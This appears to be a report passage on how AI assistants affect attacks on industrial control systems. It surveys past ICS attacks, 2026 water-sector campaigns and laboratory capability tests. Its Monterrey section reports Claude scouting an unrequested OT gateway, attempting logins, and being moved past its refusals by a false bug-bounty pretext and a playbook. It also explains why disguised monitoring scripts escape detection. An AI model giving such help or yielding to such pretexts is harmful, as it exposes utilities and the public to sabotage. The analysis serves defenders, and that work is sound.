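Some users need to bypass an interlock, for instance to test a sensor. An assistant can help them without describing how to disable anything. It can suggest looking for a service mode in the manufacturer's manual, help draft the risk assessment, propose substitute protection for the approver to consider, and list what to test afterwards. On a site with a functioning permit system, the technician loses little if the assistant leaves out the method, because the site's own procedure covers it.

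Withholding bypass instructions does more harm at small firms, which may have no permit procedure. DGUV's respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 37.1% of machines in companies with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 23.1% in large ones. A small firm may have nobody else to ask, but it may also have nobody to notice a dangerous bypass, so the instructions are probably not the help it needs most. The assistant can't confirm from a chat that a permit exists, and how far it should trust a user's word is a separate problem.

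## What did past attacks on industrial systems require?

The operators at Institute got past their interlocks easily because they worked there. To damage a plant, an outsider needs a motive, time, access to its equipment, an understanding of its controllers, and enough knowledge of the physical process to predict what a change will do. An AI assistant can supply knowledge and perhaps save time, so its effect on the risk depends on whether past attackers lacked knowledge or something else.

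The public record only partly shows what past attacks required. Companies rarely disclose intrusions, and an attempt that failed because the attacker didn't understand the equipment may leave nothing to report. These gaps probably make expertise look less important than it was.

### A former contractor in Queensland

In early 2000, Vitek Boden caused failures at the sewage pumping stations of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia. Pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms did not reach the central computer. Staff first looked for faults in the newly installed control system. Boden had supervised work on that system for the contractor that installed it, had left that job, and had then failed to get one with the council.

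According to Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss, who reconstructed the case in 2008, Boden interfered at least 46 times over about two months. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage reached parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. The interference ended when police stopped Boden's car and found a laptop and radio equipment in it. A court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

Boden already knew the stations and had the means to reach them, so an assistant would have added very little. He differed from other people with the same knowledge because he had a grievance. The case also shows how long sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault when the saboteur knows how the equipment normally fails.

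### Attacks built around one plant

Researchers discovered Stuxnet, the best-known malware aimed at industrial equipment, in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, which had thousands of centrifuges. The plant had no internet connection, so the malware had to travel on portable media. It changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has acknowledged this.

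Stuxnet's developers needed the layout of one plant and a detailed understanding of how its centrifuges fail. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the malware on centrifuges of the same kind. Ralph Langner, a control system specialist who analysed the code, argued that the attackers wore the machines out slowly to stay hidden, which would mean that their own caution limited the damage.

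The 2017 TRITON attack targeted a safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to the security company FireEye, the intruders spent almost a year in the company's networks before they reached the safety system's engineering workstation. They had to write software for a product whose inner workings the manufacturer had not published. They also benefited from a mistake at the plant, which had left the safety controllers' key in the programming position.

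In August 2017 the safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion. FireEye concluded that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage. Nobody has established what they would have done next. The plant escaped damage partly because the attackers made a mistake and partly because its safety system was designed to shut it down when a fault occurred. In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges over the intrusion against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

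### Power cuts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors lost power for several hours, until staff drove to the substations and restored it by hand. A joint analysis by the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, traced the intrusion to deceptive emails sent at least six months earlier. The attackers collected staff logins and switched off substations through the distributors' own control systems. Switching off the substations required little electrical engineering, although attacking three companies at once took planning.

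A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour by attacking a single transmission substation. This time malware issued the switching instructions, so its developers had to understand the equipment well enough to automate the switching. Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the attackers also tried to disable protective devices so that restoring the power would damage equipment, but failed because of errors in their code.

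US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with both attacks in 2020. The second attack needed more expertise but achieved less. This suggests that detailed knowledge of equipment is hard to turn into damage, even for a well-funded state team with a year's practice.

### Attacks through weakly protected equipment

In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began breaking into Israeli-made controllers at US water utilities and other sites. The FBI and its partner agencies attribute the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of the armed forces, and report victims in several US states and other countries. The controllers were reachable from the internet and still had default passwords (*IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, 2023). The attackers put an anti-Israel message on the screens.

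The best-known victim was the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* says the attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking water supply line there, and describes the campaign as likely opportunistic. TechRadar's *Suspected Iranian cyberattack on key US infrastructure probed by security agency* quotes CISA as saying that the utility immediately took the system offline and switched to manual operation, and that there was no known risk to its water. The attackers needed hardly any knowledge of pumps or water treatment, and they seem to have picked the controllers for where they were made rather than for their use in waterworks.

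In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos linked the outage to malware it named FrostyGoop, but did not name a culprit. The attackers had probably entered through an internet-facing router nine months earlier. They then made the heating controllers report wrong measurements, which the system treated as real. The outage ended when staff corrected the controllers. The attack required a working knowledge of a common type of controller and enough understanding of heating to see that false readings would disrupt it.

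On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, found that the attackers got in through internet-facing network devices that required only a password to log in. Some of the equipment behind these devices still had default passwords. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the software on control devices, and the grid operator lost its connection to the sites, but the sites kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data, and the heat stayed on. Investigators have linked the attack to Russia but disagree about which group carried it out.

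The intruders had spent months inside the heating plant's network and had stolen information from it. But the wind and solar farms were harmed mostly because of ordinary security lapses, and the attackers there came closer to wrecking computers than to manipulating turbines.

### The disputed case of Oldsmar

Many lists of industrial attacks include a 2021 incident at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. That February, the county sheriff announced that an intruder had used remote access to raise the set point for sodium hydroxide more than a hundredfold. Sodium hydroxide is a caustic chemical used in small doses to control acidity. An operator saw the set point change on the screen and reversed it.

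In 2023 Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time of the incident, said an employee's mistake was the more likely cause. The FBI then said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the change. If Braithwaite is right, investigators mistook an error by someone with valid access for an attempt to poison a town. An intrusion remains possible, but the case is poor evidence of what attackers can do, so the comparison below leaves it out.

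### The July 2026 campaign against US water systems

In April 2026 the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and CISA warned that Iranian-affiliated actors were exploiting PLCs in US infrastructure. They updated the warning on 22 July, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. A much larger wave followed on 26 and 27 July, when attackers targeted OT at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the state's IT agency and the security company LevelBlue. Michigan reported nine affected systems.

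Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI by 30 July, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). A week later, the attacks had reached at least a dozen states, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

The attackers connected to controllers exposed to the internet and changed the controllers' passwords and network settings. Staff could no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases could not control it. CISA (2026) warned that the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes and advised even well-run ones to check their connections. Operators, vendors or contractors may have installed a cellular modem for remote access that appears in no records and that routine security scans miss.

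#### Effects on service

Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a town may tell residents to boil their water before anyone has found contamination. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that US officials confirmed boil-water notices and a switch to manual operation at some utilities.

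The attacks caused very little disruption elsewhere. Braham, Minnesota, restarted its plant within 90 minutes and never lost water, and Plymouth switched to manual operation, according to ASIS International. All nine systems in Michigan kept running safely, with no known effect on public health. There appear to be no public reports of anyone falling ill because of the attacks.

The FBI and EPA attribute the variation in harm mainly to differences between the plants: whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it, which model it was, what its equipment did, and whether staff could run the site by hand. The same intrusion could therefore cause one town to lose water pressure and another to lose only its remote readings. The attackers may not have known in advance which of these would happen.

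Staff in at least one organisation noticed differences in controller logic across several sites and discovered that someone had modified the programs, which is worse than a lockout. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, adds that the attackers in some cases disabled shutdown processes and alarms without the operators' knowledge. Neither of the agencies' 30 July alerts mentions this. If it is correct, some of the attackers interfered with protective functions as well as locking people out.

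#### How many systems?

CISA published the first federal count on 21 August. It reported malicious activity in July "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector, commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem (quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*). Some coverage, including SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), reported this as a count of utilities rather than systems.

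CISA's wording is looser than that. An internet-exposed system could be a whole utility or a single controller, and an attacker can target a system without getting into it. So the number of utilities whose service suffered is probably well below 100, but no agency has published it. The campaign was wide compared with earlier attacks, but even 100 separate utilities would be fewer than one in a thousand of the country's public drinking water systems.

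#### Who was responsible?

Many people suspect Iran, but no US agency had publicly blamed a particular state or group for the whole campaign by late August. CISA's guidance did not discuss who the attackers were, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. LevelBlue finds the July attacks consistent in technique and timing with earlier activity by Iranian-affiliated groups, but treats their involvement as "a credible working hypothesis rather than a confirmed conclusion". *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) goes further and calls the attacks Iranian.

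Private-sector evidence became stronger in November, when Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), an analysis of the group behind the 2023 attacks. The group had spent 18 months assembling rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). It had rented some of them more than two years before the government's advisory. Its targets included water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain.

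This makes Iranian involvement more likely, since the group had prepared for such attacks and had a record of them. But it is a company's assessment, and it doesn't show that the same people carried out every incident in July. According to the 2023 advisory, CyberAv3ngers has also claimed attacks in Israel that never took place, so a claim of responsibility from the group would not be proof.

It is also unclear whether the attackers had inside information. Micro-Comm, a supplier to the water sector, had a data breach and advised its customers to change their passwords. The company says the FBI described the breach as opportunistic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*. The FBI and EPA warn that utilities served by the same outside firm may have similar network setups, which would let an attacker use the same method against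 many of them. No public evidence connects the Micro-Comm data to the July attacks.

#### Did the attackers use AI?

Officials have not established that the attackers used AI, and neither of the 30 July alerts mentions it. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) connects the water attacks with an August federal warning about AI-generated attack code. But that warning concerns Siemens controllers, and at the end of July the FBI had seen only Rockwell controllers in the water incidents. The lack of any mention in the alerts doesn't rule out AI, because a utility locked out of a controller can't tell how the intruder learned to do it.

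The attacks can be explained without AI. The group that Unit 42 describes had plenty of time to read manuals and try out the software, and the lockouts used ordinary functions of the equipment.

### The reported shutdown of a British power plant

On 22 August 2026 the Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government has confirmed part of this. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, said a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", which he did not name (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The energy department said the wider energy system was never at risk (BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days*, 2026).

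The evidence for the four-day shutdown and the Iranian connection comes from the Telegraph's unnamed sources. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same actor was behind the British and American attacks, but said the type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown. Unit 42's finding that CyberAv3ngers targeted British organisations is consistent with the story but does not confirm it.

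No public evidence shows whether the intruders manipulated the generator or its owner switched it off as a precaution while investigating. The two possibilities would require very different amounts of expertise from the intruders, so the case can't help show what attackers need to know.

### Was expertise the barrier?

Experts told Sabin that AI reduces the time and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment. Mueller said attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals to attack it successfully. Their claim implies that a lack of expertise used to hold attackers back. The table compares the cases on that point. The knowledge ratings are estimates based on what the attackers did, since nobody has published what they knew.

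| Attack | How the attackers got access | Knowledge of equipment | Knowledge of the process | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Former contractor's equipment and experience | High, from the job | Moderate, from the job | Arrest |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Portable media | Very high | Very high | Attackers' wish to stay hidden |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Stolen logins | Moderate | Low | Manual switching |
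| Ukraine, 2016 | Long intrusion into the grid operator | High | High, if damage was the aim | Attackers' errors; quick restoration |
| TRITON, 2017 | Long intrusion; key in the wrong position | Very high | Unknown | Attackers' error; safe shutdown |
| US water, 2023 | Exposed controllers, default passwords | Low | Very low | Manual operation |
| FrostyGoop, 2024 | Probably an exposed router | Moderate | Low to moderate | Repair by staff |
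| Poland, 2025 | Weakly protected network devices | Moderate | Low | Blocked malware; sites kept generating |
| US water, July 2026 | Exposed controllers | Low for lockouts, higher for changed programs | Mostly low | Manual operation; many controllers only monitored |

Past attackers could disrupt services without much expertise, but physical destruction seems to have required much more. The 2015 attack on Ukraine cut power to far more people than the more sophisticated attack a year later, and attackers with little apparent interest in water treatment interrupted American water supplies. Stuxnet is the only attack in the table known to have wrecked machinery at its target, and it required far more knowledge than any other.

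Exposed controllers with weak passwords are an old problem, and anyone could have attacked them. Attacks have been less common than this would suggest, most likely because few people wanted to carry them out. Criminals can usually earn more by encrypting a company's office computers, and states risk retaliation. Most of the attacks in the table came during a war or a serious confrontation between states. The July 2026 campaign, if it was Iranian, took place during Iran's war with the United States and Israel.

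However, there is good evidence that a lack of knowledge has held some attackers back. In December 2025, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies described pro-Russian hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) who had got into industrial systems through exposed remote connections. These groups wanted to cause damage but often misunderstood the processes they were trying to disrupt. They rarely appear in histories of industrial attacks because they achieved so little.

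CyberAv3ngers mostly defaced screens in 2023. More recently, it has extracted controller programs, changed or deleted control logic, and manipulated the values operators see, according to IntelFusions' summary of Unit 42's findings. A comment in WaterWorld's *What recent cyberattacks reveal about securing water utility OT* also mentions reports that the 2026 attackers seemed familiar with PLC programming. The group already had the access and the will to attack in 2023, so it has probably learned more since then and also decided to do more harm.

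### Which attacks could an assistant's knowledge affect?

An assistant would make little difference to the attacks at either end of the table. Someone who can log in with a default password and lock out the staff doesn't need the controller explained. A team attempting another Stuxnet needs confidential details of one plant and probably similar machines to test on, neither of which an assistant has.

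The attacks in between are more worrying. An intruder who has reached a controller may have its program but not understand it, like a technician new to a site. Both need the program explained, and that explanation could let the intruder move from a crude lockout to deliberate interference with the process. Unit 42 believes the attackers probably used standard engineering software, so their activity could look like authorised work, and their questions to an assistant might too.

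Insiders with partial knowledge also belong in this group. Boden knew the whole system, but an aggrieved office employee or a contractor from another trade may have a valid login and no idea what the controllers do. An explanation could be all such a person still needs to carry out an attack.

Attackers may need time as much as understanding. The servers Unit 42 found held software for controllers from several manufacturers, and each product takes time to learn. An assistant that sped up this learning would let a group attack more kinds of equipment or prepare in less than 18 months. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI gives attackers more speed and reach, while old problems such as exposed equipment remain.

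Attackers would also get wrong answers. The models in *DiagnosticIQ* often missed a reversed alarm condition, and an intruder who relied on such an answer might have no effect on the plant or might trip it into a safe state. A few failures matter little to a group that tries the same thing at dozens of small utilities, but they matter more in a long, secret intrusion like TRITON, where one error exposed almost a year's work.

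## How have attackers used AI against industrial systems?

Two documented cases from 2026 show how attackers have used AI against industrial systems. In January an intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models inside the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, but failed to reach the plant's equipment. In August US agencies warned that attackers were aiming AI-written scripts at Siemens controllers, though the agencies described the group as mostly preparing. There appears to be no confirmed public case in which an attacker with AI help damaged industrial equipment or interrupted a service.

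### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

The utility serves about five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). It was one target in a campaign against Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the campaign through publicly available traces, including long conversations with Claude.

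Gambit asked the industrial security company Dragos to examine the material on the water utility. In *AI in the Breach*, Dragos analyzes more than 350 artifacts, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. This record is unusually direct, because investigators normally see only what an attacker leaves on the victim's computers and have to guess how the attacker worked.

The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude planned the work and wrote the attack software, while the GPT models processed the collected data and produced reports in Spanish. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between a plant's equipment and its office network and lets staff monitor and control the equipment. Although the intruder had not asked for OT systems, Claude classified the gateway as a high-value target because of its link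 to critical infrastructure and recommended prioritizing it, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

A single password protected the gateway. Claude read the vendor's documentation and made two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. The intruder then went back to stealing data elsewhere. SecurityWeek reports that Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached any control system or seen how the plant was running.

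Dragos judged that the models added speed but no new industrial capability. The techniques were well known, and public sources document many of them. Claude tested and revised its tools as it went, so work that would normally take days or weeks took hours. It also recognised the gateway within hours of the intruder entering the office network, which takes a person considerably longer. The attackers broke into several of the other victims by hand, according to Gambit's findings in Cybersecurity Dive (2026), so AI was not essential to every part of the campaign.

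A summary of Dragos' full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, states that the intruder had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that "the AI provided it". This is consistent with the judgement above. Claude did nothing that a specialist couldn't have done, but this intruder was not a specialist, and uplift depends on what the particular person could have done without the model.

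The knowledge was fairly basic, and anyone could have learned what the gateway was for by looking up its name, but someone stealing tax and voter records had little reason to look. Dragos notes that far more attackers know office networks than know OT, and that AI can steer those who know office networks towards industrial targets. That seems to be the most worrying part of the case, although the evidence comes from a single intruder who gave up when the password attempts failed. Knowing that a plant's equipment is within reach also doesn't give a data thief a reason to damage it.

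If one of the passwords had worked, the intruder would still have needed to know what the pumps and valves did and which changes would cause harm. The intrusion ended too early to show whether Claude could have explained this.

### How the companies and the victims responded

Claims Journal reports that Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's findings, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. Anthropic also said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse. OpenAI said that its tools had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had also banned the accounts. But Gambit and Dragos both report that GPT models helped the intruder. The models may have refused openly malicious requests and accepted others that looked like ordinary data analysis, but the published accounts don't establish whether this happened.

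Claude also refused at times. The intruder claimed to be working on a bug bounty, in which organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws. During an exchange about Mexico's tax authority, Claude objected to instructions to delete logs, because honest bounty hunters need a record of their work. The intruder then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. Anthropic says Claude still refused some requests after that.

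The request to delete logs exposed the pretext because it didn't fit the story. A false story about maintenance might contain no such contradiction, since a technician and an attacker can both begin by asking what an unfamiliar server does and how staff log in to it.

Some of the alleged victims dispute Gambit's account. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco said attackers had affected only federal networks. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. The water utility had not commented when the news came out, so the public account of that incident comes from the two security companies. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it first published its findings, and had an obvious interest in attention. Dragos's separate analysis makes Gambit's claims about the utility more credible, especially because it found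 that the attempted attack on OT had failed.

### AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. They warned that attackers were looking for poorly protected Siemens controllers exposed to the internet. The attackers used AI and public information about these controllers to write attack scripts, which they disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts gave them read and write access to the controllers, including their programs.

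The most affected sectors include manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food. The targeted models include safety controllers, and the agencies list manipulation of safety interlocks as a possible consequence.

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA assess that the activity is "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" to develop capabilities and prepare for disruption. They say the attackers test their scripts on particular controller models and use read access to learn how a site works, so that they can make harmful changes later. The agencies also report some writes to controllers, possibly as a test or preparation, but describe no resulting damage.

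The agencies' strongest claim about AI is that it is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working attack scripts for industrial systems. The advisory gives outsiders little evidence with which to check this. It does not state the number of victims, include a sample of the code, explain how the agencies know that AI wrote it, or compare these attackers with others who worked without AI. It also does not name the AI models, so it is unclear whether a commercial assistant with safeguards wrote the scripts.

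The advisory does not identify the attackers. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not answer before publication. The agencies may have good reasons for saying so little, since publishing the scripts would give them to other attackers, and explaining how the agencies obtained the scripts could reveal how they monitor these groups.

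Industry sources were less alarmed. A Siemens spokesperson said the company had not identified "increased attack levels or unknown vulnerabilities" in its industrial products, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI-backed campaign targets vulnerable Siemens S7 devices* (2026). Jon Braley, who directs threat intelligence for two industry groups that share security information, had not heard from their members of any specific attacks. Siemens calls the activity a "potential active threat" in its security bulletin, while the agencies say the risk is not theoretical.

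These statements do not refute the advisory. Quiet reconnaissance would produce few complaints, and Siemens has a commercial reason to reassure customers. But no one outside the government appears to have publicly confirmed the scripts. It was also unclear in August whether the people behind them were connected to the July attacks on American water systems.

### Why the disguise works

An ordinary monitoring program reads the tank level, pump states and any active alarms from a controller every few seconds or minutes and displays them on a screen. An attacker studying the station wants the same information because it shows how the station normally behaves. The attacker's program and the monitoring program both send valid requests, and many controllers respond to both.

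The disguise is hard to detect because the attacker's script does monitor the controller. Someone who found it on a plant computer could easily assume a contractor had installed it. According to the advisory, owners who rely on outside firms may not know that their controllers are exposed.

Attackers can blend in with normal work without AI. CyberAv3ngers, the Iran-linked group whose preparations Unit 42 described, has also connected to controllers through legitimate industrial communication to avoid notice, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026).

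The agencies list some technical signs of these scripts, but many of their warning signs concern who is connecting, from where, when, and whether anyone ordered the work. The first column below lists five of these. The other two columns illustrate how each sign could have an innocent cause and which record would help to check it.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | Record that would help |
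|---|---|---|
| Connection from a computer that is not an engineering workstation | A contractor's laptop | List of approved devices |
| Changes outside the planned maintenance period | An emergency repair | On-call log |
| Activity at night, or timed like an automated script | A scheduled monitoring program | List of approved software |
| Connection from an unexpected country or network | The vendor's support team abroad | Vendor's service record |
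| Changed settings with no work order | A technician who left the paperwork until morning | Work order filed afterwards |

The technician who repaired the pumping station's float at night could have triggered several of these warning signs. A plant can clear up such a case with a phone call if it knows whom to call. Small utilities that don't use work orders can't use the last sign, and they may not have a list of approved devices either.

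The signs are also more useful for catching outsiders than insiders. A disgruntled employee, or an intruder who has taken over an engineering workstation, could work during normal hours from an approved computer. The only odd sign might be a missing work order, and many small adjustments are made without one.

A general chatbot usually has none of these records. If someone asks it for a script that logs a tank level every minute, it cannot tell which computer the script will run on or whether the plant's owner knows about it.

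### AI-written malware that did not work

In April 2026 the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware apparently meant to disrupt Israeli desalination plants and raise the chlorine in their water to unsafe levels. Dragos had already examined the malware in March. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* calls it a poor attempt to generate industrial malware with a language model. The code was broken, showed little or no knowledge of desalination, and relied on invented details about the plants' computers, which Dragos thinks were probably the model's guesses.

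Dragos estimates that, beyond fixing the code, making the malware work would take months of research into water treatment and the particular victim, and probably an intrusion into the victim's network to collect the necessary information. CyberScoop reports that Dragos's analyst dismissed the malware as "hype". DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* also concludes that the malware would not work as intended, but gives the malware's author more credit than Dragos does for understanding how someone might disrupt a plant.

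ZionSiphon shows that AI hallucinations can mislead attackers as well as technicians. Attackers have a harder time checking an invented detail because they can't inspect the equipment in person. Dragos says its analysts regularly find OT attack tools that don't work, some of them written by AI. These failures deserve some weight because they get much less attention than successful attacks.

These cases are also a weak guide to what attackers could do now. Dragos inferred from the code that a language model had written it, but nobody has publicly identified the model or the author. A more capable author might have got much further with the same model, and newer models are better at planning attacks on industrial systems, at least in laboratory tests like the one described in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

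### What did AI add?

Experts disagree about whether AI gives attackers expertise they lacked, speeds up what they could already do, or matters little compared with the equipment's poor security.

Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". Samuel Linares of the consulting firm Accenture similarly argues in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that the newest models can guide a person who knows nothing about operational technology into doing very dangerous things with it.

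The Monterrey case supports a weaker version of this claim. Claude gave a newcomer enough knowledge to find an industrial target and try to break into it, but the attempt failed. ZionSiphon's author needed the specialised knowledge that Ben Am considers unnecessary. Neither case shows AI supplying the understanding of a physical process that destructive attacks like Stuxnet required.

Dragos's finding at Monterrey fits the second view, that AI mainly makes attackers faster. Brian Proctor, who runs the OT security company Frenos, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Proctor was describing people who previously could not have written the scripts, so the first two views are more alike than they seem. Many programmers could learn to write software for an industrial controller with months of work, but few would bother. An assistant that does the work in an afternoon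 saves them time and, in practice, gives them a skill they didn't have.

The time AI saves attackers could matter most for rare equipment. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that only 12 of a given system might exist in the world. Studying such a system used to be a poor use of an attacker's time, because the work could never be reused. Wieczorek puts the cost with a language model at "$3 and three minutes". The figure is presumably not literal, but his reasoning is sound. Obscurity has given plants with unusual equipment some protection, which is probably weakening.

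The main evidence for the third view is attacks in which AI has no known role. In October 2026 attackers tampered with the temperature controls of refrigeration units at hundreds of French supermarkets to try to spoil food. The Hacker News reports that the controllers were poorly secured and links the attack to the Iran-linked group. There seems to be no public evidence that attackers used AI in either this attack or the July campaign against American water systems. Both affected equipment more than any industrial attack in which AI is known to have helped. Braley told TechCentral.ie that many of the reported attacks on controllers seem to result from weak security processes and hard-to-maintain hardware.

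On the present evidence, poor protection explains most of the harm so far, and AI's clearest contribution is speed. That speed can make poor protection more dangerous. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for the security company Finite State, told Alspach that AI lets attackers carry out more "run-of-the-mill attacks", and faster. A small town with an exposed controller may have escaped so far because attackers didn't have time to get to it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* similarly concludes from Monterrey that AI makes common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit, even though the attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated.

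Most of the experts who have commented work for companies that sell security products or advice, and they benefit when a threat seems new. Dragos also sells such products, and its advice to invest in detection suits its business. But Dragos found that the models added no new industrial capability and that ZionSiphon was harmless. These findings are more persuasive because they go against its commercial interest.

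The public record probably understates how often attackers use AI. Researchers know about Claude's role at Monterrey because they found the conversations. If the intruder had hidden them better, the utility might have seen only failed logins. When an attacker asks a chatbot to explain a stolen controller program, the question leaves no trace at the plant. The AI provider may have a record of it, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

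## What can AI models do to industrial equipment in tests?

Claude never reached any industrial equipment at Monterrey, but researchers have tested in laboratories what AI models do when they can reach it. In the most informative test so far, AI agents with network access to a real controller drove a simulated process into a harmful state, and kept it there, in 31% of attempts. The best model did so in 79%. There appears to be no published trial of how much AI helps a person attack industrial equipment, though that is what matters most for an assistant that only answers questions.

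### What each kind of test can show

In the cheapest test, a model writes an attack plan. This shows whether it can put facts about a target into a workable order, but nobody carries out the plan, so mistakes may go unnoticed. In a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks, the model must act and respond to the results. However, a range can leave out the awkward behaviour of real equipment. Laboratory tests on real controllers avoid that problem, but the controllers usually run a simulated or small-scale process because few researchers can afford to wreck a real plant.

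All of these are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do by itself. They don't directly measure uplift, since a model may succeed at something its user could have done just as easily without it. It may also fail alone but supply the one fact its user was missing. To measure uplift directly, researchers have to compare people who have AI with similar people who don't.

### Written plans

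Frenos, an industrial cybersecurity company, asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, Sabin reported in October 2026. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, less often than the best foreign model with downloadable weights (36.2%). The best American model with downloadable weights succeeded 5.2% of the time.

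Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or easily tell whether the low scores reflect poor planning or refusals. Frenos also gave the models information about the targets that a real attacker would have to collect. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if the results sound alarming. Still, scores varied so widely between models that a claim about what "AI" can plan means little without the name of the model.

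### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run many of them through two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

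Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the corporate attack, in three of ten attempts, but it could not finish the industrial attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from April 2026. GPT-5.5 could not finish the industrial attack either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish the industrial attack, in three of ten attempts. It also finished the corporate attack in six of ten (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

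The first version got stuck in the parts of the range that simulate ordinary office computing, so its failure was weak evidence about its industrial skills. The later success is easier to interpret, because a model has to get through both those parts and the industrial ones to succeed. The improved version kept the name "Mythos Preview", so a score under that name could be out of date while the model was still described as new.

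Models with downloadable weights performed less well. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose maker was about to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the corporate attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished it in one of ten attempts. That one success shows that the ability is no longer limited to models that a company can switch off.

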